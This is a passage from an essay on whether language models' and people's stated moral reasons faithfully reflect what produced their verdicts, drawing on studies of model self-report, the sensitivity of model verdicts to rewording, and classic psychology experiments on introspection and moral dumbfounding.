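A second way to shorten the answer is to name the largest consideration. If "nobody asked Ana" had a weight of 1.5 and the others still had 1, it would be the largest, with about 7% of the support. It would pass the ranking test, which requires that no unstated consideration on the same side contribute more. Suppose, though, that twelve of the others are different expressions of one prejudice against Ana, about her accent, her name, her clothes and so on. Together they weigh eight times as much as the stated reason, but each weighs less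 than it does, so the answer still passes. The ranking test detects a large omitted reason only if the network represents it as a single consideration, and a network that spreads concepts across many features may well not do so.

The remaining option is to report a set of weights, which prevents both tricks if the list is complete and the reports are accurate. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with invented characters, training on accurate reports raised the correlation between the models' reported and learned weights from about 0.5 to about 0.75. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the learned weights that a straight-line relationship with the reports accounts for, which was 25% to 29% before this training and about 55% after.

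The training also improved reports about preferences that the team had not instilled. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, using only the models' existing ideas of what each character would like. Here the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned more than the particular weights in their training examples. Researchers have used the same method on people.

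None of these choices was a moral one, though, and Plunkett and colleagues inferred the learned weights from the models' choices without examining activations. The reports matched a pattern in behaviour, and models with different internal steps could produce the same pattern. The team leaves open whether the models introspected, because training on a character's choices might have separately taught them to describe that character's preferences.

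The experiment also assumes that weighted attributes add. Each character multiplied every attribute by its weight, added up the results and chose the option with the higher total, and the regression that recovered the weights assumed the same rule. This was reasonable for choices that the team had built that way, but moral considerations may interact. An ordinary regression on the runner's four kinds of weather gives heat and rain a weight of 1 each, so it predicts that hot, wet days are the worst for running, but days that are only hot or only wet are worse. If a model judged the weather as the runner does, a self-report of those weights would match the regression exactly but misdescribe the model's judgement.

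In Ana's case, all the true weights on the side of the verdict are 1, and a correlation with weights that don't vary is undefined. The researcher would have to compare each reported weight with the true one instead. Even a perfect list of weights could mislead about a single verdict, because a model could report its general policy correctly and still have taken this particular answer from memory, as in the exam case.

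A better short answer for the manager might be, "Many small things count against it, mostly to do with fairness, and no single one decides it." He would then know that asking Ana won't be enough. A researcher could also test each part of this answer by measuring each consideration's effect on the score, removing the fairness considerations as a group, and removing the considerations one at a time.

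### When rewording tips a near-tie

The verdict about Ana has a comfortable margin, but in a near-tie, one weak consideration or a change of wording can decide the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, and explained their verdicts. They then judged altered versions of the same posts.

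Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is within the 4% to 13% range for how often the models' verdicts changed when they judged the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. On a smaller set of unedited posts, asking the models to explain before giving a verdict altered 22.8% of the verdicts.

The changes were concentrated in close cases. Rewording a post was more likely to change a model's verdict if its verdicts also varied when it judged the same post repeatedly. The paper reports inconsistent correlations for this link, 0.37 to 0.71 in its summary and 0.23 to 0.49 in its results. It also gives two figures for how often verdicts of "no one at fault" changed, 30.2% and 54.0%. Both are far above the 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

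In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. DeepSeek's explanation was that he had tried to influence her decision instead of respecting her autonomy, although her autonomy was also at stake in the original version.

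Suppose ten considerations of weight 1, including her autonomy, favour blaming him, and his concern for her health counts against blame with a weight of 10. The score for blame is 0, so the model doesn't blame him. If the new sentence adds 1, the score becomes 11 − 10 = 1, and the model blames him. Removing any one of the eleven items favouring blame would bring the score back to 0, so all eleven are necessary, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. None is sufficient on its own to outweigh his concern for her health, each supplies 1/11 of the support, and all are on the active pathway. Her autonomy and his choice of words therefore get identical results on every criterion.

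To separate them, researchers have to specify what they are comparing the verdict with. Her autonomy is part of why the model blamed him at all, but only the new sentence explains why it blamed him this time and not before. "He should have respected her autonomy" could accurately report something that counted and still mislead readers, who would expect the same verdict however he told the story.

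Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models' explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations" because their tone and moral vocabulary shifted with how the story was presented and how the question was formatted. One would expect this if the models reached a verdict first and justified it afterwards. But an interaction could produce the same behaviour. His certainty might have made the model give her autonomy a weight of 2 instead of 1, and the explanation would then name the consideration whose weight had changed. Only examining the activations could distinguish this from rationalization. His certainty may also be relevant, since a man who sees nothing wrong in pressing his girlfriend may be more overbearing than one who has doubts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such additions can carry moral evidence, and that even a change in point of view may affect how responsible someone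 seems.

Changes that clearly ought to matter can have a similar effect. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely, on average, to break the rule. A shift of 10 points changes the favoured option if the probability of breaking the rule starts at 45%, but not if it starts at 10%. A researcher who counts only changed verdicts will therefore find that a consideration matters mostly in near-ties, even if it shifts the probability by the same amount in every dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer avoid this by reporting the size of the shift separately from the rate of changed verdicts and the proportion of dilemmas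 close to 50%.

When a model gives two different verdicts on an unchanged post, the difference comes from the random draw by which the program picks words, and no moral consideration explains it. A faithful explanation could still list the considerations that counted on each side, but it would also have to include that the decision was close. The explanations in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study did not reliably indicate this. Retelling a post in the third person changed more verdicts than any other edit (27.3%), yet it made the explanations sound slightly more certain, adding about one confident word for every 1,200.

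## Would human moral reasons count as faithful?

People also give short explanations for verdicts that may rest on many considerations. Psychologists have tested such explanations for decades, usually by changing something in a situation, measuring how much the change affects people's behavior, and asking them what influenced them. This method resembles editing a model's prompt, so the results are relevant to the same four criteria, although many of the experiments don't concern moral verdicts.

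### Influences that people leave out

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson made a famous case against human self-explanation. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

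This result bears on necessity, because some people would have chosen a different pair if the stockings had lain in a different order. Suppose a woman says she picked her pair because it was sheer. All four pairs were equally sheer, so sheerness can't explain why she preferred this one. But it may still have been on the active pathway, if she handled the last pair, liked how sheer it was and stopped looking. In that case, her explanation would leave out the effect of the order, but it would not be made up.

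Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the influences they studied may often have been necessary for people's responses without being sufficient, so people may often have been right that something else mattered more. In their study of word associations, for example, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the cues when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent.

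If the cues never stopped anyone from giving the expected answer, about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so without the cue. The others needed the cue, but they presumably also needed to know the brand, as in an AND gate. "It's the best-known detergent" could therefore be a true but incomplete explanation for both groups.

Other errors are harder to excuse. In another study, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. If 86% really had felt an increase, opposite effects on the other readers are unlikely to have cancelled it out in the average. So on average, the reported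 influence wasn't necessary and had a share close to zero.

People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them like him less, when their dislike of him had actually lowered their opinion of the features. This is a failure on the active pathway, because the stated cause came after the verdict it was supposed to explain.

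The example closest to morality comes from experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, which Nisbett and Wilson review. People who overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room are less likely to help if they believe that others can hear it too. When Latané and Darley asked participants whether the presence of others had influenced them, they consistently said no. Yet some of those who did nothing would have helped if they had been alone. Nisbett and Wilson point out that participants may have been reluctant to admit that something so trivial had influenced them. If so, some of the denials were insincere rather than mistaken, but they were still unfaithful.

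None of this shows how often everyday explanations fail. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. But they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports.

### Shared theories about what influences us

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people make these errors because they infer the causes of their judgements from shared beliefs about which causes are plausible, rather than observing them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The files differed in five respects, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw a file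 said how such facts would influence their own judgements.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

These results bear on attribution share because they compare how much each fact mattered with how much people said it mattered. The readers described their own judgements much as outsiders described them. Their shared beliefs happened to be right about the intelligence ratings but were close to useless for the other ratings.

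The experiment is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation rests on only five facts. Each woman read only one file, so the "true effects" are differences between groups, and nobody knows what influenced any particular reader. A woman who said the spilled coffee had made her like the applicant more could have been right about herself even if it had the opposite effect on most people.

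Nisbett and Wilson argue that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a sensible test of introspection, but faithfulness requires less. If a doctor infers from a psychology textbook that confidentiality must have influenced her verdict, and it did, her explanation accurately describes how she reached it. However, a person who relies on common beliefs about what influences people will be wrong whenever the influence is an uncommon one.

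*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by distinguishing a mental process from its causes. It argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by assuming that introspection is supposed to reveal the causes rather than the process itself. That may answer their objection to introspection, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons are accurate. "Because it is sheer" is a claim about what led to the choice, and a person can be wrong about that while being fully aware of deciding.

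### Keeping a verdict after losing the reasons

The best-known evidence about moral reasons in particular comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), in which Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed American students. In one story, an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) reports that only 20% of the students initially said this was OK. The others mentioned the dangers of inbreeding or emotional harm, and the interviewer replied that the story ruled these out. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

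Jonathan Haidt concluded that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and construct the reasoning afterwards. Their stated reasons would then resemble the argument that Lehrer's lawyer found after the cards had convinced him. But people can also keep a verdict after losing reasons that helped produce it. Suppose a student's disapproval rests on the risk of pregnancy, damage to the siblings' relationship and a rule against incest, each with a weight of 3. The siblings' consent counts against disapproval with a weight of 2.

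| Reasons the interviewer has removed | Score for "wrong" |
|---|---|
| None | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Risk of a child | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Risk of a child, damage to the relationship | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| All three | 0 − 2 = −2 |

The verdict stays the same after the first two rebuttals, even though each reason supplied a third of the support and was on the active pathway. No single reason was necessary, but each was part of a cause under Halpern's definition. A student who began with "they might have a disabled child" could therefore have been reporting a real reason. When a verdict persists after one or two rebuttals, that shows only that it was overdetermined.

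If the student still disapproved after losing all three reasons, something unstated, perhaps disgust, must have been supporting the verdict. If disgust had a weight of 3, it would raise the last score to 1. But the original score would then have been 10, and the three stated reasons would still have supplied three-quarters of the support. Dumbfounding could also occur in a student for whom disgust supplied all the support. The interview can't distinguish these students. At most, it shows that they left something out, and even this assumes that the interviewer really removed the stated reasons.

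Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, tested that assumption. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

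They then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they selected from a list of possible harms fell from about 2 to 0.3. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose the option that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. So the students looked dumbfounded, but all 21 also said they couldn't believe the story's claim that nothing bad would follow, and 19 couldn't believe that the relationship would be unaffected.

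In ablation terms, the interviewer had removed the harm from the students' answers but not from their beliefs. Royzman and colleagues pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, and all of them agreed that they had been wrong to drop those reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they had to answer as if no harm were possible. Some had even dropped reasons that the argument didn't touch, such as that the siblings *could* have harmed each other. If these beliefs produced the verdict, the students' report was unfaithful when they said "I have no strong reason."

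It is less clear whether the beliefs produced the verdict. The students answered the questions about belief after giving their verdicts, and people who already disapprove may become more inclined to expect harm. Expecting something bad was also not enough for disapproval, since 5 of the 7 students who thought the siblings' behaviour was OK doubted that it would have no bad consequences. Doubt about the relationship separated the groups better, as 19 of the 21 students who disapproved had this doubt, compared with 1 of the other 7.

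In a third study, Royzman and colleagues spread the questions over six weeks so the verdict would be less likely to influence the later answers. They also allowed for people who think an act can be wrong without harming anyone. They then estimated dumbfounding at about zero. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes on this research, 14 people in the study had no supporting reason by this standard, and only 3 of them disapproved.

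### Risk as the missing reason

Stanley and colleagues suggest a reason for condemning the siblings that is compatible with the story. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, but most people still condemn him for the risk he took. The siblings might likewise have acted wrongly by risking harm. The interviewer's reply that no harm occurred doesn't answer this objection, even for people who believe the whole story.

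To test whether risk influences such verdicts, Stanley and colleagues gave 636 people one of two stories, about first cousins who have sex or about a woman who eats flesh from a donated corpse. Half then read about three ways the behaviour could have caused harm. The others read about three neutral ways events could have differed, such as the cousins being in Switzerland instead of France. Reading about the possible harms raised the average wrongness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the woman.

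This is the human version of a steering experiment, so it doesn't show how much thoughts of risk contributed when nobody mentioned risk. In an earlier experiment with 205 people, perceived wrongness in the story about the cousins had a correlation of 0.61 with perceived risk and 0.80 with disgust. Disgust is therefore a serious alternative to risk as an explanation for the judgments. The correlations can't establish that it was the stronger cause, because disapproval may increase disgust, and Stanley and colleagues note that the research on dumbfounding had not manipulated people's emotions.

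Later studies have confirmed that people become dumbfounded. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) described the direct evidence as still limited to the original interviews. More recently, *Just wrong?* reported dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The paper presents this as a challenge to Royzman and colleagues, and cites earlier tests in which a principle against harm couldn't adequately explain the responses. But it allows that the new results might also be consistent with people perceiving harm implicitly.

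The replications show that people in several cultures keep verdicts they say they can't justify. They are less informative about whether those people had reasons, because a person may fail to put a reason into words or may answer a different question. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying a judgement of the offender's character than when justifying a judgement of a harmless but offensive act. Someone who thinks the siblings reckless may therefore have a good reason, but for a verdict the interviewer didn't ask about.

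Haidt and Björklund also reported that occupying people's attention with a second task increased dumbfounding without changing their verdicts. This suggests that finding a justification takes more effort than reaching a verdict, and is some evidence that the verdicts didn't require conscious reasoning. But harm or a rule could still have influenced them through a quicker process. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, finds that moral verdicts can bias the reasoning that follows them. Even so, as with a model's written reasoning, a reason that someone states only afterwards can still be the one that led to the verdict.

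### Unstated principles and reversed positions

*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) presents people's inability to give a rational basis for their convictions as a central motivation for the view that moral judgement is intuitive. But Cushman, Young and Marc Hauser had found in 2006 that this inability depends on which moral distinction is involved. They gave people pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect. People tended to judge harm more harshly when it was caused by action rather than inaction, when it was intended as a means rather than foreseen as a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. When asked to explain their judgements, most could state the distinction between action and inaction, but far fewer could state the one between means and side effects.

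Each pair works like a necessity test because only one feature changes. People correctly identified the feature that changed their verdicts for some principles but left it out of their explanations for others. An explanation that mentioned only the number of victims might still be true, because the number could have influenced both verdicts equally, but it couldn't explain why the verdicts differed.

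A 2012 experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg produced a more striking failure. People rated how much they agreed with statements about moral issues. The researchers used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some statements while leaving the ratings in place, then asked people to explain their answers. Many people didn't notice and defended the opposite of what they had marked. The researchers call this choice blindness.

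This bears on the active pathway. A person who agreed that a government may monitor its citizens to fight terrorism can't have done so because monitoring violates their privacy. If she gives that reason after researchers reverse the statement, it did not produce her original answer and is false as an explanation of it. She may have formed a new opinion when she read the altered statement, and the reason may be faithful to that opinion.

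The trick shows that people can sincerely explain a verdict they never gave. Their explanations of their real verdicts may be more accurate, because someone who can improvise a defence may still remember her actual reasons when she has any. A listener would struggle to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by how convincing an explanation sounds.

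### When people report their weights well

The strongest evidence that people's reasons can be faithful comes from choices about homes and films. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the actual weights, which they estimated from the choices.

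Some people use shortcuts instead of weighing every attribute. For example, they might base the decision on a single attribute. Morris and colleagues therefore also estimated whether each person weighed every attribute or used one of six alternative methods built from three common shortcuts, and asked people whether they had used each shortcut.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
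|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The weights are relevant to attribution share, and the correlations are impressive. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. The reports were also close in absolute terms, differing from the estimated weights by an average of about 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on a scale from −1 to 1.

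About half the people in the two studies of homes used only one attribute, compared with 15% in the study of films. Someone who chooses by size alone can easily report that, and all four criteria give the same result because size is necessary and sufficient for her choice, gets all the credit and is the only consideration on the active pathway. The second row of the table is a better guide to complicated moral verdicts, and the correlations there are only slightly lower. The average was also similar when Morris and colleagues left out attributes to which people had reported giving almost no weight, so people weren't scoring well just by knowing what they had ignored.

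The question about method comes closer to the active pathway because it concerns how the considerations led to a choice. People did worse on this question, though their reports were still more accurate than random guessing, which would have been right about 17% of the time. Most people in the home studies were wrong about at least one shortcut. The researchers also inferred the method from choices alone, so they couldn't distinguish between processes that lead to the same choices.

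Morris and colleagues then repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately, but their average correlation was still lower than that of the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that people knew something about themselves that their behaviour and common beliefs didn't reveal. Morris and colleagues think introspection is a plausible source of this knowledge, though they accept that people might instead have had private theories, such as "I'd hate a small home". A report based on either source could be faithful.

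These results don't contradict the stocking study. Morris and colleagues showed people nine attributes in a table and asked only about influences those people had just been considering. No question in the survey would have revealed a tendency to choose the option on the right. People may therefore report accurately how much each consideration they noticed influenced them, while missing one they didn't notice, much as GPT-4o cited ambiguity in the bake sale question and left out the men's wealth.

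As in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, the weights describe a policy over many choices rather than any single one. The model assumes that each person's weights stay constant and that attributes don't interact, although supplementary analyses found no strong violations of these assumptions. The researchers also told people at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, which few people do when they face a moral question in ordinary life.

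Morris and colleagues didn't test moral choices, and they warn that accuracy may be lower in social ones, where people may not want to discover or reveal their biases. A moral version of the task could give doctors 100 cases like the epilepsy case that differ in danger, secrecy and harm to public trust. The cases should also vary something doctors would be reluctant to mention, such as the chance of a lawsuit or the patient's social class. If every factor were respectable, doctors would have little opportunity to leave out an influence they didn't want to admit, which is the omission that matters most.

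### What a removal test on a person would require

All these experiments changed what people saw, heard or thought about. None altered the brain's representation of a moral consideration while leaving the situation the same, as a researcher does when she ablates a model's confidentiality feature. The evidence about people is therefore behavioural and has the limits of any test based only on inputs and outputs.

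A person can't be rerun either, because once a doctor has judged a case, she remembers it, and her answer to a second version may reflect a wish to be consistent. Researchers work around this by averaging over people, as in the stocking study, or over many choices by one person, as in the home studies. Neither method shows what this doctor would have said about this patient if nobody had spoken in confidence.

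Interfering with the brain directly wouldn't easily solve the problem. A magnetic pulse can briefly disturb a region, but it affects whatever the cells there are doing, so the result would resemble removing ten attention heads more than removing one reason. To match the tests on models, a researcher would have to find the activity that represents confidentiality, suppress it without suppressing the concern for trust, and leave the rest of the brain free to respond. She would also need the doctor's stated reason to compare with the result.

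These experiments show that people sometimes omit influences, credit factors that had no effect and mistake effects for causes. They didn't apply the mechanistic tests, so we can't conclude that people fail them. The evidence is weakest on sufficiency, because none of the experiments took a case with only the opposing considerations, added the stated reason and checked whether the verdict changed.

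### The parity argument

According to the parity argument, a standard of faithfulness that most people would fail is too strict for a model. Even the behavioural evidence seems to support this argument. People's moral reasons are often incomplete or wrong, yet we argue with people about their reasons and let doctors and judges make important decisions.

The force of the comparison with people depends on the criterion. Necessity is too strict for both people and models because a verdict often has several supports, and we can see this without comparing the two. Omission is different, because a common human failing isn't automatically an acceptable standard for models. If bystanders don't realise that other bystanders affect them, that is a reason to warn people about the effect, and it hardly excuses a model that hides an influence on its advice. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar lesson when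 they cautioned social scientists against relying on people's accounts of what had influenced them.

Comparing models with humans can affect how much unfaithfulness we should tolerate, but it can't make an unfaithful reason faithful. Whether confidentiality produced a model's verdict doesn't depend on how well doctors explain theirs. But if a hospital's only alternative is a doctor whose explanations omit just as much, rejecting the model for its omissions alone would be unreasonable. This seems to me the part of the parity argument worth keeping, and it requires measuring how much both the model and the doctor leave out.

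One reply is that we have other grounds for trusting people. A patient may have known her doctor for years, and a doctor who gives dishonest reasons can lose her licence. We also share a background with other people, which might help us guess what they have left out, but the experiments cast doubt on this. Observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study made nearly the same mistakes as the readers, and people who only heard about Latané and Darley's experiments also denied that bystanders would make a difference. A shared background can make a false explanation more convincing because the listener would have given it too.

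The other supports are stronger, but they mainly justify trust in a doctor's conduct. A long record of good decisions is a reason to follow her advice, even if she explains it poorly. A model can also build such a record, and a hospital can test it on far more cases than it could test a doctor on. But a single model may advise thousands of patients, so one hidden influence could distort all of its advice in the same direction. Doctors share some biases too, but others vary from one doctor to the next.

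Researchers can also try to ablate a model's sense of confidentiality, which nobody can do with a doctor's. It is fair to ask for such evidence where it is available, just as a court may ask for footage from a street that has a camera without dismissing witnesses from streets that don't. How much evidence to demand should depend on the effort needed to get it and the stakes of the decision.

### Reasons as commitments

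A more radical reply is that people may not mainly be reporting causes when they give reasons. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people who say what they believe or value are partly committing themselves to live up to it, and that others help hold them to it. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons largely to justify themselves to others and to persuade them. Someone who gives a reason also tells others what standards they can expect her to follow.

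Suppose that on Monday a doctor stays silent about a patient only because she fears a lawsuit. Her fear has a weight of 4 and the risk to colleagues a weight of 3, so the score is 1. Confidentiality has no weight at all, but she tells her colleagues that it was her reason. They take her at her word. On Friday she has another patient and no lawsuit to fear. Because she has publicly committed herself to confidentiality, she now gives it a weight of 4:

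Monday: 4 (lawsuit) − 3 (risk) = 1

Friday: 4 (confidentiality) − 3 (risk) = 1

Confidentiality met none of the four criteria on Monday, but it meets all of them on Friday. Without it she would now tell the employer, and it is enough to outweigh the risk. It also supplies all the support for silence and is on the active pathway. Her statement helped make confidentiality her reason later in the week, but it couldn't change what had produced the verdict she was explaining.

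Commitment should not be a fifth criterion, because whether a stated reason governs the speaker's later conduct is a separate question from whether it is faithful. The example shows that a reason can be a commitment without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. Another doctor may keep a secret on Monday purely because it is confidential, say so, and change her mind about confidentiality by Friday. Her explanation was accurate even though it did not commit her to anything lasting.

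People also use a stated reason to predict what the speaker will do next, so the new subject still matters. The first doctor's false explanation would have been the more useful one to a patient who wanted her own secret kept on Friday. People in the choice blindness experiment might also have later acted on the positions they had been tricked into defending. If so, their reasons would have been good predictors of their later answers, despite being unfaithful to their original ones.

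Commitment is harder to apply to models than this suggests. Within one conversation, a stated reason stays in the text and can influence the model's next answer, so a researcher can delete it and check whether the answer changes. A new conversation normally begins without the stated reason, unless the system stores it. If the model then protects the next patient's confidentiality, it does so because its parameters haven't changed, and it would have done so even if it had never given a reason. The hospital would be relying on a stable tendency that existed before the explanation. It can measure that tendency by running the model on many cases, some involving a confidence and some not.
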